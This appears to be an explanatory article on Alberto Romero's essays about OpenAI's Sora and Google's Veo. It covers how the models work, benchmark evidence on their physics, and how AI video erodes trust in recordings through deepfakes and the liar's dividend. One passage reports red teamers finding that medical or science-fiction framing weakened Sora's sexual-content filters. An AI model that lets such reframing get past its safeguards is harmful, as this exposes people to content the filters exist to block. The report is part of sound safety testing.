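# Alberto Romero on OpenAI's Sora and AI-generated video

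## What has Alberto Romero written about Sora and AI video?

Sora was a text-to-video model, which produces video clips from written descriptions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced it in February 2024, opened it to paying customers that December and closed it in April 2026, according to a notice at the top of its launch post, *Sora is here* (2024). Its main rival was Veo, a series of models from Google DeepMind. Alberto Romero, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI and culture, published six essays on these systems between February 2024 and June 2025. They cover the technology, trust once anyone can fabricate a convincing video, and how an endless supply of such video might affect viewers.

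Romero introduces himself to readers of The Algorithmic Bridge as "a writer who once tried to be an engineer". The philosophy website IAI also lists him as an analyst at CambrianAI, a research firm. He accepts no advertising or sponsorship and charges for subscriptions instead, so part of his work is behind a paywall. He marked his first 1,000 paying subscribers in December 2023 and had almost 25,000 subscribers in total by April 2024, two months after his first Sora essays.

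Romero is both enthusiastic about AI and critical of it, and he has defended holding both views. In the free opening of *The World Must Reconcile AI Skepticism and AI Optimism*, an undated essay, he complains that people sort everyone who talks about AI into opposing camps, when a person can reasonably hold views from several of them. He sees a "non-trivial probability" that AI does more harm than good on its current course, but he also ranks it, "done well", among the best things humanity has ever attempted. He argues that these attitudes are compatible because the technology moves too fast and too unpredictably for one fixed stance on all of it. When he writes about AI video, he likewise often admires the engineering and regrets the consequences in the same essay.

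### The six essays

1. *OpenAI Sora: One Step Away From The Matrix*, 16 February 2024. Romero held that Sora was far ahead of every competitor and, more important to him, a first and primitive "world simulator", OpenAI's term for a system that reproduces how the physical world behaves. The full text is free.
2. *OpenAI Sora: You Can't Believe Your Eyes Anymore*, between 19 and 25 February 2024. AI video, he argued, will take away the ease of trusting what a recording shows, and people will soon forget that they ever had it. The full text is free.
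3. *OpenAI Sora Turbo: A Very Expensive Slot Machine*, 10 December 2024. He found that the version OpenAI released too often ignored the prompt and got physics wrong, though he thought it too early to write the technology off. The free text ends after a three-point summary, and the body of the essay is for subscribers.
4. *You Must See How Far AI Video Has Come*, between 16 and 22 December 2024. Google's Veo 2 had left Sora well behind, he wrote, and people were gaining the power to put any fantasy on screen while losing the ability to tell it from fact. Romero marked the essay as paid in a later roundup, *Weekly Top Picks #93*, but the full text is now open.
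5. *Google AI Video Just Changed Everything*, 26 May 2025. With Veo 3, in his view, an era of AI video had begun, and the technology was more advanced than most people realised. The free text covers his collection of example clips and stops at the heading "10 huge implications of high-quality AI video".
6. *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame*, June 2025. He predicted that platforms able to generate videos, and to tune them directly to hold attention, will be far more addictive than feeds of clips that people make. The full text is free.

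Four of these dates are inferred. Romero wrote the first essay the day after OpenAI's announcement and the second in the week after that. *Google DeepMind's new Veo 2 AI video generator trounces OpenAI's Sora* (Meyer, 2024) reported the launch of Veo 2 on 16 December. In his essay on Veo 2, Romero dates the Sora Turbo piece to "last week". That essay is also missing from *Weekly Top Picks #92* (2024), his roundup of Monday 16 December. The TikTok essay is missing from *Weekly Top Picks #110*, dated 2 June 2025, and advertises a discount that expired on 1 July.

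Romero's second essay covers only what people lose to AI video, and in it he promised a companion on what they gain. The companion probably never appeared in that form, since ten months later he was still referring to "the two articles" he wrote when OpenAI announced Sora. The Veo 2 essay covers some of the companion's intended subject under the heading "Win something, lose something".

His opinion of Sora itself changed quickly in December 2024. On December 10, he advised readers to stay curious and compared the product with GPT-1, OpenAI's unremarkable first GPT model. Within two weeks, once he could compare it with Veo 2, he was calling Sora "terrible".

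### How Sora makes a video

Sora is a diffusion transformer. It turns noise into images or video step by step, using a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. OpenAI outlined the method in a technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), which it published when it announced Sora.

First, one network compresses raw video, both within each frame and across time, into a much smaller numerical representation called a latent. OpenAI then cuts the latent into spacetime patches, small blocks of video that each cover part of the frame for a short time. The transformer handles these patches as language models handle tokens, the word fragments that are their basic units. A still image counts as a one-frame video, so the same model can also learn from photographs and produce them.

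In training, the model receives patches with added noise, *x′*, and a caption for the clip, *c*, and learns to predict the clean patches, *x*. It does this by learning a function *f* such that *f*(*x′*, *c*) is as close as possible to *x*. Because the caption is one of the inputs, the model learns which clean video goes with which words.

To make a new clip, Sora runs this process on a grid of patches that contain only random noise, with no original to recover. The grid's dimensions set the length and shape of the finished video. The transformer estimates what clean patches would look like given the user's text and removes some of the noise, repeating this over many steps until a coherent latent remains. A decoder, which OpenAI trained alongside the compression network, turns that latent into frames.

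The model works on many frames at a time instead of drawing them one after another. OpenAI says in its announcement, *Sora* (2024), that this solved the hard problem of keeping a person or object the same after it passes out of view.

Earlier systems usually cropped or trimmed their training videos to a standard format, such as four seconds at 256 by 256 pixels. OpenAI kept videos at their native size. It compared Sora with a version of the model trained only on square crops, which sometimes left its subject half outside the picture. OpenAI also generated the same clips at successive stages of training, and quality rose markedly with the amount of computation. It showed sample videos for both comparisons but gave no scores. Romero relied on the kind of scaling shown in the second comparison when he predicted that the step from Sora to Sora 2 would match the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT.

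A text-to-video model can only learn to follow detailed instructions if its training videos come with detailed descriptions, and most videos don't. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model to write highly descriptive captions for every video in the training set. It had first used this technique, called recaptioning, for its image generator DALL·E 3. According to OpenAI, recaptioning improved both the general quality of the videos and their prompt adherence, which is how closely a video matches the written description. When a user types a short prompt, a GPT language model first expands it into a long caption, presumably because Sora learned from long captions.

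Romero explained Sora's design as a combination of DALL·E 3, the diffusion part, and ChatGPT, the transformer part. That works as a first approximation, and he was right that the patches let the model treat video much as ChatGPT treats text. But it could mislead a reader into picturing two finished products joined together. Sora is a single network that OpenAI trained on videos and images, and it took mostly techniques from the two older systems.

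### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI stated near the top of its technical report that the report would not include "model and implementation details". It did not give the parameter count, patch size, compression ratio or number of noise-removal steps, and it disclosed little about the training videos beyond how it captioned them. Romero put "technical" in quotation marks for this reason, and complained that the report had too little detail for anyone to replicate the work or understand it deeply. The education company DeepLearning.AI also noted, in *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, how few details OpenAI had released.

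Romero had no facts about Sora's training data, so he passed on two guesses. One was that some of it came from Unreal Engine 5, software that renders 3D scenes for video games, because the errors in Sora's clips looked like those of such engines. The other was that it included data from NeRF, a method that reconstructs 3D scenes from photographs. He expected that outsiders would never learn everything the training data contained.

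A month later Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, about Sora's training data. Murati said the company had used "publicly available data and licensed data", as PetaPixel reported in *OpenAI's CTO Won't Discuss Training Data for AI Video Generator Sora* (2024). Stern's film showed scenes from the cartoons *Ferdinand* and *SpongeBob* next to Sora's output. The resemblance was plain, but it can't establish what was in the training set. When Stern asked about YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, Murati replied, "I'm actually not sure about that." She confirmed that OpenAI had used material from the stock-footage company Shutterstock, according to Techzine's *Confusion about training data model Sora that generates videos* (2024).

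OpenAI said somewhat more about Sora's training data in December, in the *Sora System Card* (2024), the safety document that accompanied the release. It listed public data, mostly from standard machine-learning datasets and web crawls; private data from partners such as Shutterstock; feedback from AI trainers, testers and employees; and custom datasets developed in-house. Romero's complaint still largely applies, because OpenAI did not say which websites it had crawled, how much data came from each source, or whether the custom datasets included game-engine footage.

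### From announcement to release

The public could not use Sora when OpenAI announced it on 15 February 2024, as Scientific American noted in *Everything to Know About OpenAI's New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora*. OpenAI gave access only to some artists, designers and filmmakers and to red teamers, specialists who try to make a system produce harmful output. It said it first wanted to put several safety measures in place, including a tool to recognise Sora's videos and filters against prompts for extreme violence, sexual content or the likeness of celebrities. Romero, who is rarely generous to the company, gave it some credit for showing the model early. He thought this gave society the warning that OpenAI had not given before ChatGPT.

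The testing lasted almost ten months. By OpenAI's count, more than 300 early users in over 60 countries made over 500,000 requests. Red teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations between September and December, after an earlier round on a version without the product's safeguards. They found, for example, that a medical or science-fiction setting in the prompt weakened the filters against sexual content, and OpenAI added more protections. The artists objected that the visible watermark got in the way of their work, so OpenAI let paying users download clips without it but kept hidden metadata that identifies the video as Sora's.

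On 9 December 2024 OpenAI released the model as Sora Turbo. "Turbo" referred to speed, and Romero warned his readers not to take it for a better model or for Sora 2. Sora had its own website, but access came with two existing ChatGPT subscriptions. Romero gave the terms the next day, and they agree with those in BGR's *OpenAI Finally Releases AI Video Generator Sora To The Public*:

| | ChatGPT Plus | ChatGPT Pro |
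|---|---|---|
| Price per month | $20 | $200 |
| Videos per month | up to 50 | up to 500, plus unlimited low-priority ones |
| Highest resolution | 720p | 1080p |
| Longest clip | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |

Plus subscribers got the full 50 videos only at 480p, and fewer at 720p. Even the Pro limit of 20 seconds was a third of the length of the minute-long clips OpenAI had advertised in February. Someone who subscribed only for Sora and used the whole monthly quota paid 40 cents a clip on either plan, and on Plus got about four minutes of footage in total. Failed attempts also counted toward the quota, so Romero's slot machine comparison fits, at least for Plus subscribers, who had no unlimited queue to fall back on.

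OpenAI restricted Sora to adults and excluded the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Romero wrote "the EU" instead of the European Economic Area, which also includes Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed AI regulation for the delay in the EU without naming a specific rule.

Many people in the permitted countries could not sign up at first either, because demand was so high that OpenAI had closed new registrations by 10 December. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's Sora*, registrations were open again by 16 December, the day Google DeepMind announced Veo 2.

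## Is Sora a simulator of the physical world?

Sora is not a simulator in the strict sense. A simulator keeps a record of where things are, updates it by rules and responds when someone intervenes. Sora's footage often looked as if a simulator had made it, but objects also vanished without cause, and nobody could intervene in a scene while the model was generating it. Researchers have since found that newer and better models still break simple laws of motion. Romero came closest to this answer in his essay of 10 December 2024, which fell between two more enthusiastic ones.

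### Romero's three verdicts

When Romero called Sora a primitive world simulator in February 2024, he conceded in The Algorithmic Bridge that it sometimes failed so badly that "dream physics" was a better name. For the label he relied on four abilities that OpenAI had listed:

- **3D consistency.** As the camera moves, people and objects move coherently through space.
- **Object permanence.** People, animals and objects often survive being hidden or leaving the frame.
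- **Lasting changes.** A painter's strokes stay on the canvas, and a man who eats a burger leaves bite marks.
- **Digital worlds.** When a prompt mentions Minecraft, Sora renders the game and also controls the player.

OpenAI had not built any rules about objects or 3D space into Sora. It called the model's abilities in these areas "purely phenomena of scale" and concluded that larger video models were a promising path to capable simulators. Its evidence was a set of sample clips, without measurements, and it admitted that Sora got shattering glass wrong and did not always show food changing when someone ate it.

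Romero also quoted Jim Fan, an AI researcher at Nvidia, who went further than OpenAI and wrote that Sora "learns a physics engine implicitly" from massive amounts of video. Romero himself thought that Sora might have picked up some physical rules, but that its eerie failures showed the ability was not robust.

After Sora Turbo's public release, Romero reported doors that behaved unrealistically and objects that changed shape, and wrote that such errors contradict the simulator label. He added that the critic Gary Marcus attributed them to deeper flaws that scaling might not fix. Romero also suspected that OpenAI had given up some quality for speed, in which case Turbo's errors are weaker evidence about the February model.

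In his next essay he compared Sora Turbo with Veo 2 on the same prompts, including a bartender mixing a cocktail and a pair of hands slicing a tomato. He wrote in The Algorithmic Bridge that Veo 2 was so reliable that it was no longer a slot machine but an ATM. The only benchmark that mattered to him was "Can it fool me?" That is a sensible test for someone who wants usable footage, but it can't settle whether a model simulates anything, because a clip can fool a viewer and still get the physics wrong. In May 2025 Romero compared sports clips from Veo 2 and Veo 3 and noted that complex movement "remains elusive".

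### Plausible frames and a tracked world

"World simulator" covers two different abilities, and a little notation separates them. A text-to-video model draws a whole clip, *V*, from a probability distribution that depends on the caption, *c*:

*V* ~ *p*(*V* | *c*)

Training raises the probability of clips that look like real footage with similar captions. The formula contains no ball, speed or force.

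A simulator works with a state, *z*ₜ, which holds the relevant facts at time *t*, such as positions and speeds. A rule, *F*, computes the next state from the current one and from any action, *a*ₜ. A rendering function, *R*, then draws the frame, *I*ₜ, that a camera would record:

*z*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

*I*ₜ = *R*(*z*ₜ)

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same definition, but without the action. Under this definition, a video is physically coherent if some series of states both obeys the laws of motion and produces the video's frames.

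Suppose a ball of negligible size rolls at a steady 50 centimetres a second towards a box 40 centimetres wide, and the camera takes ten frames a second. The state is the ball's position and speed, and at every frame *F* adds 5 centimetres to the position. While the ball is behind the box, *R* doesn't draw it, but *F* keeps adding 5 centimetres, so the ball comes out after eight frames. If someone slows it to half speed just before it disappears, it comes out after sixteen. If a brick behind the box blocks its path, the ball doesn't come out.

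A video model can produce the undisturbed clip without keeping track of any of this. Its training footage is full of objects that pass behind others and reappear on the far side, so a clip in which the ball does the same is probable. The two clips might even match frame for frame. The difference shows only when someone changes the conditions, for example by giving the ball a speed that never appeared in the training footage.

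None of this proves that a video model has no internal state. Tracking the ball would be a good way to predict video, and a large network might learn to do it, which is in effect what Fan claimed. Marcus disagrees in *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*. He points to levitating chairs and basketballs that pass through the rim and explode, and argues that Sora predicts pixels and never computes the states of physical things. After the December release, he cited early reviews as evidence that objects still appeared and disappeared. He thinks more data would not help because there is no way to guarantee that such a system obeys physical laws. His examples show that Sora's physics was unreliable, but not that it lacked internal states, since a bad simulator would make mistakes too.

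It is easier to establish that Sora lacks an action input. Sora takes a caption, image or video and returns a finished clip, so the user cannot supply an action *a*ₜ along the way. This is also true of the Minecraft clips, in which Sora controls the player. According to *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026), in older research on world models the model works in a closed loop with an agent that acts on it. The same paper raises a problem for text-to-video models: an apple may fall because the model has captured the dynamics of the scene, or only because the prompt describes the fall. The cause is even harder to determine with Sora, because the language model that expands the user's prompt may add the fall to the caption.

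### Laws or imitation?

Nobody can simply read a law of motion out of a network's parameters, so Kang and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance or Tsinghua University, trained their own video models on a simulated world whose laws they knew. The models used Sora's basic design, and the training videos showed plain two-dimensional balls rolling, colliding or falling. Each model then generated the rest of a new video from its first three frames, and the researchers measured the error in the balls' speeds.

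For a ball rolling at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range. This was almost perfect, since the measuring method alone produced an error of 0.010. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large, although the same simple law applies. Neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced this error.

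The mistakes suggest that the models had instead learned to match new cases to similar training videos. Kang and colleagues trained one model on fast balls moving in both directions, then showed it a slow ball rolling to the right. The ball sometimes reversed direction mid-clip, apparently because the nearest match was a training video of a ball moving left. Another model had seen only red balls and blue squares. When given a red square, it turned the square into a ball, and in all 1,400 such tests it kept the colour and changed the shape.

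These results count against the strongest form of OpenAI's scaling argument, but another experiment in the same paper supports a weaker form. Each scene combined a red ball with four of eight types of object, giving 70 possible combinations, and the researchers held back ten for testing. When they trained a model on only six combinations, human judges found 67% of its test videos physically abnormal. With 60 combinations, the figure was 10%, or 24% for a smaller model. So scale helps if the added videos are varied enough that new scenes recombine familiar parts. A reader of Romero's Veo 2 essay guessed that Google's lead came from its access to YouTube, which is unconfirmed but would fit this finding.

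The study used small models in a very simple world. It shows how Sora's type of model can fail, but it can't show how often Sora did.

### Realism without physics

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) tested Sora directly in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, uses real footage of 66 situations, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. The team filmed two takes of each from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the opening, either as a single frame or as up to three seconds of video, and has to generate the next five seconds. Software then compares where, when and how much things moved in the generated and real videos, and how closely the pixels match. A score of 100 means the generated video differs from the real one no more than two real takes differ from each other.

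To measure realism, the researchers showed pairs of real and generated clips to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that can process video, and asked it to pick the generated one. An accuracy of 50% would mean it was only guessing.

| Model | Physics-IQ score | Generated clip identified |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet (several frames) | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere (several frames) | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | 22.8 | 74.8% |
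| VideoPoet (one frame) | 20.3 | 85.4% |
| Lumiere (one frame) | 19.0 | 79.8% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 14.8 | 81.3% |
| Pika 1.0 | 13.0 | 80.5% |
| Sora | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Sora was by far the most realistic and had the lowest physics score. Its last place is partly an artefact, because Sora often cut to a new shot although the prompt asked for a fixed camera, and cuts lower the score sharply. It came last on only one of the four measures, the pixel comparison, which a cut is bound to spoil. The researchers, nearly all of them at Google DeepMind, expect that a version without the cuts would do much better. But people also judged Sora's clips less physically plausible than the real ones in all 25 comparisons, and less plausible than VideoPoet's in 19 of 25.

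Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics across the eight entries. With so few models, only a very strong correlation could have reached significance, so the two may still be related. But Sora's result shows that a model can excel at one and do badly at the other, which is the weakness of Romero's "Can it fool me?"

### What Veo 3 could do

Three of the Physics-IQ researchers also worked on the most optimistic study of the period, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). The team gave Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction and looked for abilities that nobody had trained it to have. They generated 18,384 videos, covering 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they measured.

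The mazes bear most directly on the simulator question because the model has to move a red circle to a goal without crossing a wall, which requires following a fixed layout over time. Veo 3 found a valid path at least once in ten attempts for 78% of the five-by-five mazes. Veo 2, which Google had announced about five months earlier, did so for 14%. A language model rewrites the prompts for both versions, but the researchers found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone could not reliably solve the mazes from the image, so at least some of the ability seems to lie in the video model.

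The evidence on physics is thinner. Veo 3 produced clips that showed buoyancy, air resistance and burning correctly, but the researchers made only twelve attempts at each task, judged the results themselves and treated a single success as a sign of ability. They did not measure physics, saying existing benchmarks already covered it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3 a month later in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* They found it promising over short stretches but weak at long chains of cause and effect and at strict geometry, and judged it "not yet reliable" as a reasoner on its own.

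### Results from 2026

Results from the newer tests vary with how they measure physics. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) automatically generates questions about the objects, actions and physics that a clip should show, and uses a model that can interpret video to answer them. Sora 2 scored 0.69 out of 1 on physics and Veo 3 0.68, well ahead of two open models. Both scored much higher for showing the right objects, at 0.95 and 0.98.

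These physics scores may be too generous, since they depend on a model's ability to notice errors. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, found that the best of four such models could spot violations of Newtonian physics with only 67% accuracy, and that most were close to guessing. For video generators they devised a stricter test. Each scene contains two objects whose movements must stand in a known relation, whatever the camera or frame rate. For example, two blocks of different mass that slide down equally steep sides of the same ramp must arrive together. If *A* and *B* are the two quantities that should be equal, the score is

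*S* = 1 − |*A* − *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

If one block takes one second and the other takes three, the score is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. A single sliding block can look natural, and the error appears only when it is compared with a second one.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues built 529 scenes from real recordings, covering eight phenomena, including falling, rolling, collisions and pendulums. They tested six generators, among them Veo 3.1. None scored above 0.42, although all six scored about 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality. The researchers had already discarded clips in which the objects didn't make the right general movement, so the scores are, if anything, too high. Larger versions of the same models were no more consistent than smaller ones.

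*PVBench* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) found the same gap in October, using 600 prompts and software that estimates quantities such as speed and momentum from the video. The best text-to-video model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 92.2 out of 100 for following the prompt and 30.0 for mechanics and conservation laws. The researchers chose the thresholds behind these scores by hand, so 30.0 does not mean that 30% of the clips were correct. They also did not test Sora or Veo. But each of the six models they tested had its lowest or nearly lowest score in mechanics and conservation laws.

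The survey *World Models* (2026) describes current models as capturing regularities that usually go along with physical behaviour, such as things falling down, but not enforcing physical laws as hard constraints, which fits these results. A current model will therefore usually make the ball reappear from behind the box, but may well get the timing wrong.

### Was Sora 2 a ChatGPT moment?

When OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, it made a bolder comparison than Romero's analogy with GPT-3 and ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) calls the original Sora the "GPT‑1 moment for video" and says Sora 2 may be the "GPT‑3.5 moment". ChatGPT first ran on GPT-3.5, so OpenAI and Romero put Sora 2 at about the same level, but OpenAI claimed a larger advance over the original Sora by comparing that model to GPT-1 rather than GPT-3.

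The most telling improvement OpenAI describes is in how Sora 2 handles a missed basketball shot. Earlier models tended to bend reality to satisfy the prompt, so the ball might jump into the hoop. In Sora 2 it bounces off the backboard. If this holds generally, it partly answers the worry about the apple, because the physical situation in the scene now overrides the outcome the prompt seems to call for. OpenAI also says that Sora 2 can follow intricate instructions over several shots while keeping the state of the scene consistent, and that it can handle gymnastics routines and backflips on a paddleboard, where buoyancy matters.

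Part of the analogy fits well, because ChatGPT's main technical advance over GPT-3 was that it did what people asked, and better control is one of Sora 2's main advances too. The gain in physics is harder to judge because OpenAI gave examples but no test figures, and none of the benchmarks above scored both Sora and Sora 2. There is also no agreed way to match video models to language models. In the same month, Wiedemer and colleagues compared Veo 3, which later matched Sora 2 on physics questions, to a language model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, which would put Veo 3 closer to GPT-3 than to ChatGPT.

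OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, but a spokesperson said the team would continue "world simulation research to advance robotics", according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). A robot has to predict the effects of its own movements, so a simulator for robots must take actions as input, which Sora never did.

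## What is lost when video stops being reliable evidence?

Romero thinks people lose the ease of believing a recording without first asking where it came from. The evidence supports much of this. Most people are only slightly better than chance at telling good AI video from real footage, and a reminder that deepfakes exist can make them take a genuine video less seriously. But they have not started assuming that every video is fake, and politicians who dismiss genuine footage as a deepfake have had mixed results.

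### The argument of February 2024

Romero argued in The Algorithmic Bridge that Sora threatened video, the one medium people still relied on as proof. In his account, text was never trustworthy, and photographs were mostly believable until Photoshop and similar programs let anyone alter them. ChatGPT and image generators therefore added to existing distrust.

Romero knew that deepfakes had been around since 2017. Recent cases included fake pornography of Taylor Swift and a fraud that cost a multinational in Hong Kong $25 million. But he saw the earlier tools as more limited because they altered existing footage and needed technical skill, whereas anyone could use Sora to create any scene they could describe. He thought this small technical advance would have very large social effects.

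Romero cited photography as a precedent. Nineteenth-century photographers treated the camera as an artist's tool and freely removed or changed details to escape what one of them, Henry Peach Robinson, called the "tyranny of the lens". According to Romero, photographs became trusted evidence only a century later, and editing software then eroded that trust.

Romero took the term "trust flip" from the technology writer Kevin Kelly. In *The Trust Flip*, published on The Technium, Kelly writes that before photography people had to "check first and trust later". They asked whether a claim fitted what they already knew, whether the speaker was reliable and whether anyone else could confirm it. Photographs and video let them trust first. Kelly argues that generative AI has reversed the order again, so people assume every image is fiction unless someone shows that it is real.

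Kelly says the invention of photography created this trust, while Romero says it took a century to develop. If Romero is right, the trust depended on habits and institutions as well as the camera, which gives some hope that people could rebuild it.

Romero also quoted a *New Yorker* essay by the historian Daniel Immerwahr. In the passage, a modern Enver Hoxha, the Albanian dictator, could have a whole documented reality fabricated, rather than just erasing people from the records. Romero presented this as Immerwahr's warning, although the passage attributes it to "today's alarm pullers". By Romero's account, Immerwahr then suggested that people may be harder to deceive than those raising the alarm assume. Romero agreed and doubted that an "epistemic apocalypse" was coming.

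### Why adapting has a price

Romero argues that when video stops being reliable evidence, people lose a shared ground truth and "the calmness of being able to outsource our trust". He accepts that they managed without reliable images for most of history and can do so again, and he even expects them to forget that life was ever different. But he objects that nobody has given them a good reason to go back. In return for what they lose, they get a promise of a better future from OpenAI, a company he does not trust.

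In *AI Video Should Be Illegal*, Romero (2025) expanded on what people outsource, arguing that almost everything a person knows comes from someone else. Even to know who governs Spain, he has to trust the ballot count, the television stations and the newspapers. By then he thought the time to prepare for AI video had run out, and he considered whether it should be banned.

An invented example shows how fakes weaken genuine footage. Suppose that 1,000 officials face accusations of bribery and that 100 of them are guilty. Hidden cameras catch half of the guilty, which gives 50 genuine videos. Forgers then make equally convincing videos of a fraction *f* of the 900 innocent officials. If a video of an official appears, the probability that the official is guilty is

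*P*(guilty | video) = 50 / (50 + 900*f*)

| Innocent officials with a fake video | Number of fakes | Probability of guilt, given a video |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1 | 98% |
| 1% | 9 | 85% |
| 10% | 90 | 36% |

The 50 genuine videos are the same in every row, but in the last one they prove very little by themselves.

A careful newsroom could undo much of the damage. If it published 90% of the genuine videos and let through only 1% of the fakes, then even in the last row it would publish 45 genuine videos and about one fake, and the probability that a published video is genuine would return to 98%. Kelly describes a similar check, in which people judge an image by the record of whoever provides it. But for a bystander's phone video that no newsroom has checked, the probability stays at 36%.

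### Can people tell, and do they assume the worst?

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 US adults in November 2025. Participants each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half real and half from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. They classified 62.5% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the last row of the bribery table, a judgment of "real" from a viewer this accurate would raise the probability from 36% to only about 48%.

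Many participants also misjudged their own skill. The weakest quarter expected to get 59% right but got 45%, while the strongest quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Overconfident participants were more willing to share the clips, although the study can't show that overconfidence made them more willing.

How well people recognise fakes depends heavily on the type of fake. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 clips to 87 people, who were right 60% of the time overall. They recognised 79% of the clips that AI had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from text. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people were right 75.3% of the time, but many of the fakes were real videos altered by AI, some with obvious changes of style, and clips from Veo 2 were harder to recognise.

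These studies give little support to Kelly's claim about a new default. Xue and colleagues found no significant bias towards either answer. Sarfraz and colleagues report a bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic, but their averages don't support it, because participants called 36% of the real clips and 57% of the AI clips fake, or slightly less than half of all clips. The bias does appear for real nature footage, which participants called fake a little over half the time. Both experiments asked people to look for AI, so everyday viewers are probably less suspicious. Some users were fooled even in the Sora app, where they had good reason to expect AI. One comment in *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) reads, "Genuinely forgot I was watching Sora and thought this was real."

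People have lost much of their ability to tell by eye whether a video is real, but they still trust video. This is arguably worse than if they distrusted it by default, because people who checked first would be harder to fool.

### The liar's dividend

Doubt about video helps anyone incriminated by a genuine one. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. Romero's 2025 essay illustrates it with "Mr. Odep", a powerful politician caught on camera with a minor. Odep tells a journalist's employer that the video is a deepfake, and the journalist, whose only source is anonymous, gives up. AI video is illegal in the story, so Odep's accusation carries a legal threat, and Romero uses this as an argument against his own ban. The free part of the essay ends as he turns to how the journalist would fare without a ban.

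*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), the largest test, reports five experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants saw a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or falsely claimed the story was fake. Two experiments presented the same scandals both as text and as video.

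The lie worked against text in those two experiments, raising support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations. In the first, it also cut the share of people who opposed the politician from 44% to about a third. It failed against video in three of four comparisons. The exception was in November 2022, when politicians who blamed their opponents for the supposed deepfake gained 0.14 standard deviations of support. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the recent election or greater familiarity with deepfakes may explain this. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8% since the first experiment. If familiarity is the reason, the protection that video gave in 2021 has probably weakened further since this research, all of which predates Sora.

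Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) did find a liar's dividend for video in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. In early 2024 they showed a German sample of 182 people, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology from the politician or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they claimed the video was a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised.

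The gap is large, but an apology also confirms the offence, so the confession itself may explain part of it. A stronger belief that the footage was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the effect. Schiff and colleagues found that the lie lowered trust in the media compared with an apology, but neither team found a drop in any other comparison.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) measures the loss Romero describes more directly. In one experiment, people watched an actor playing a local official admit to taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 to +3. Among those who saw the genuine video, the average rating was 2.18 without a warning and 1.49 after a one-line reminder that deepfakes exist, even though the reminder did not mention this video. The groups had only about 40 people each, but the result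 matches the prediction from the bribery table that people discount real footage once they remember that fakes are possible.

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes reject false claims that a real recording is AI-generated. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol made this claim about a recording. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), most commenters rejected it because the recording contained inside jokes and local jargon that they thought AI could not produce, and some pointed to his reputation. They were checking before they trusted, as Kelly says people did before photography, but as models improve, jargon will become weaker evidence that a recording is real.

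### Video in court

Romero fears that video will lose its value as evidence of crimes. Courts, unlike ordinary viewers, can demand to know where a recording came from. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers a video must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is genuine, such as testimony from the person who filmed it. The threshold is low, and the jury then decides how much weight the video deserves.

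Lawyers have already tried to use the liar's dividend in court. According to the encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend*, Tesla's lawyers suggested in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that recorded remarks by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument in 2023. The ruling shows that an unsupported suggestion that a recording is fake may not persuade a court, but one case isn't enough to predict how courts in general will respond as fakes improve.

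In two experiments in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, participants watched a deepfake of a witness making an accusation. Warning them that the video was fake reduced its effect on their judgements of guilt but did not eliminate it. A judge who tells jurors to disregard a video exposed as fake may therefore not undo all the harm.

### Expression or deception?

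In December 2024 Romero moved away from the view that deception is the main danger of deepfakes. He argued in The Algorithmic Bridge, as an "unpopular opinion", that they matter most as a memorable way to express ideas. His example was the 2023 image of Pope Francis in a white Balenciaga coat. He wrote that nobody cared whether the Pope had worn it, but that the idea that a pope can be cool stays with people even when they know the picture is fake.

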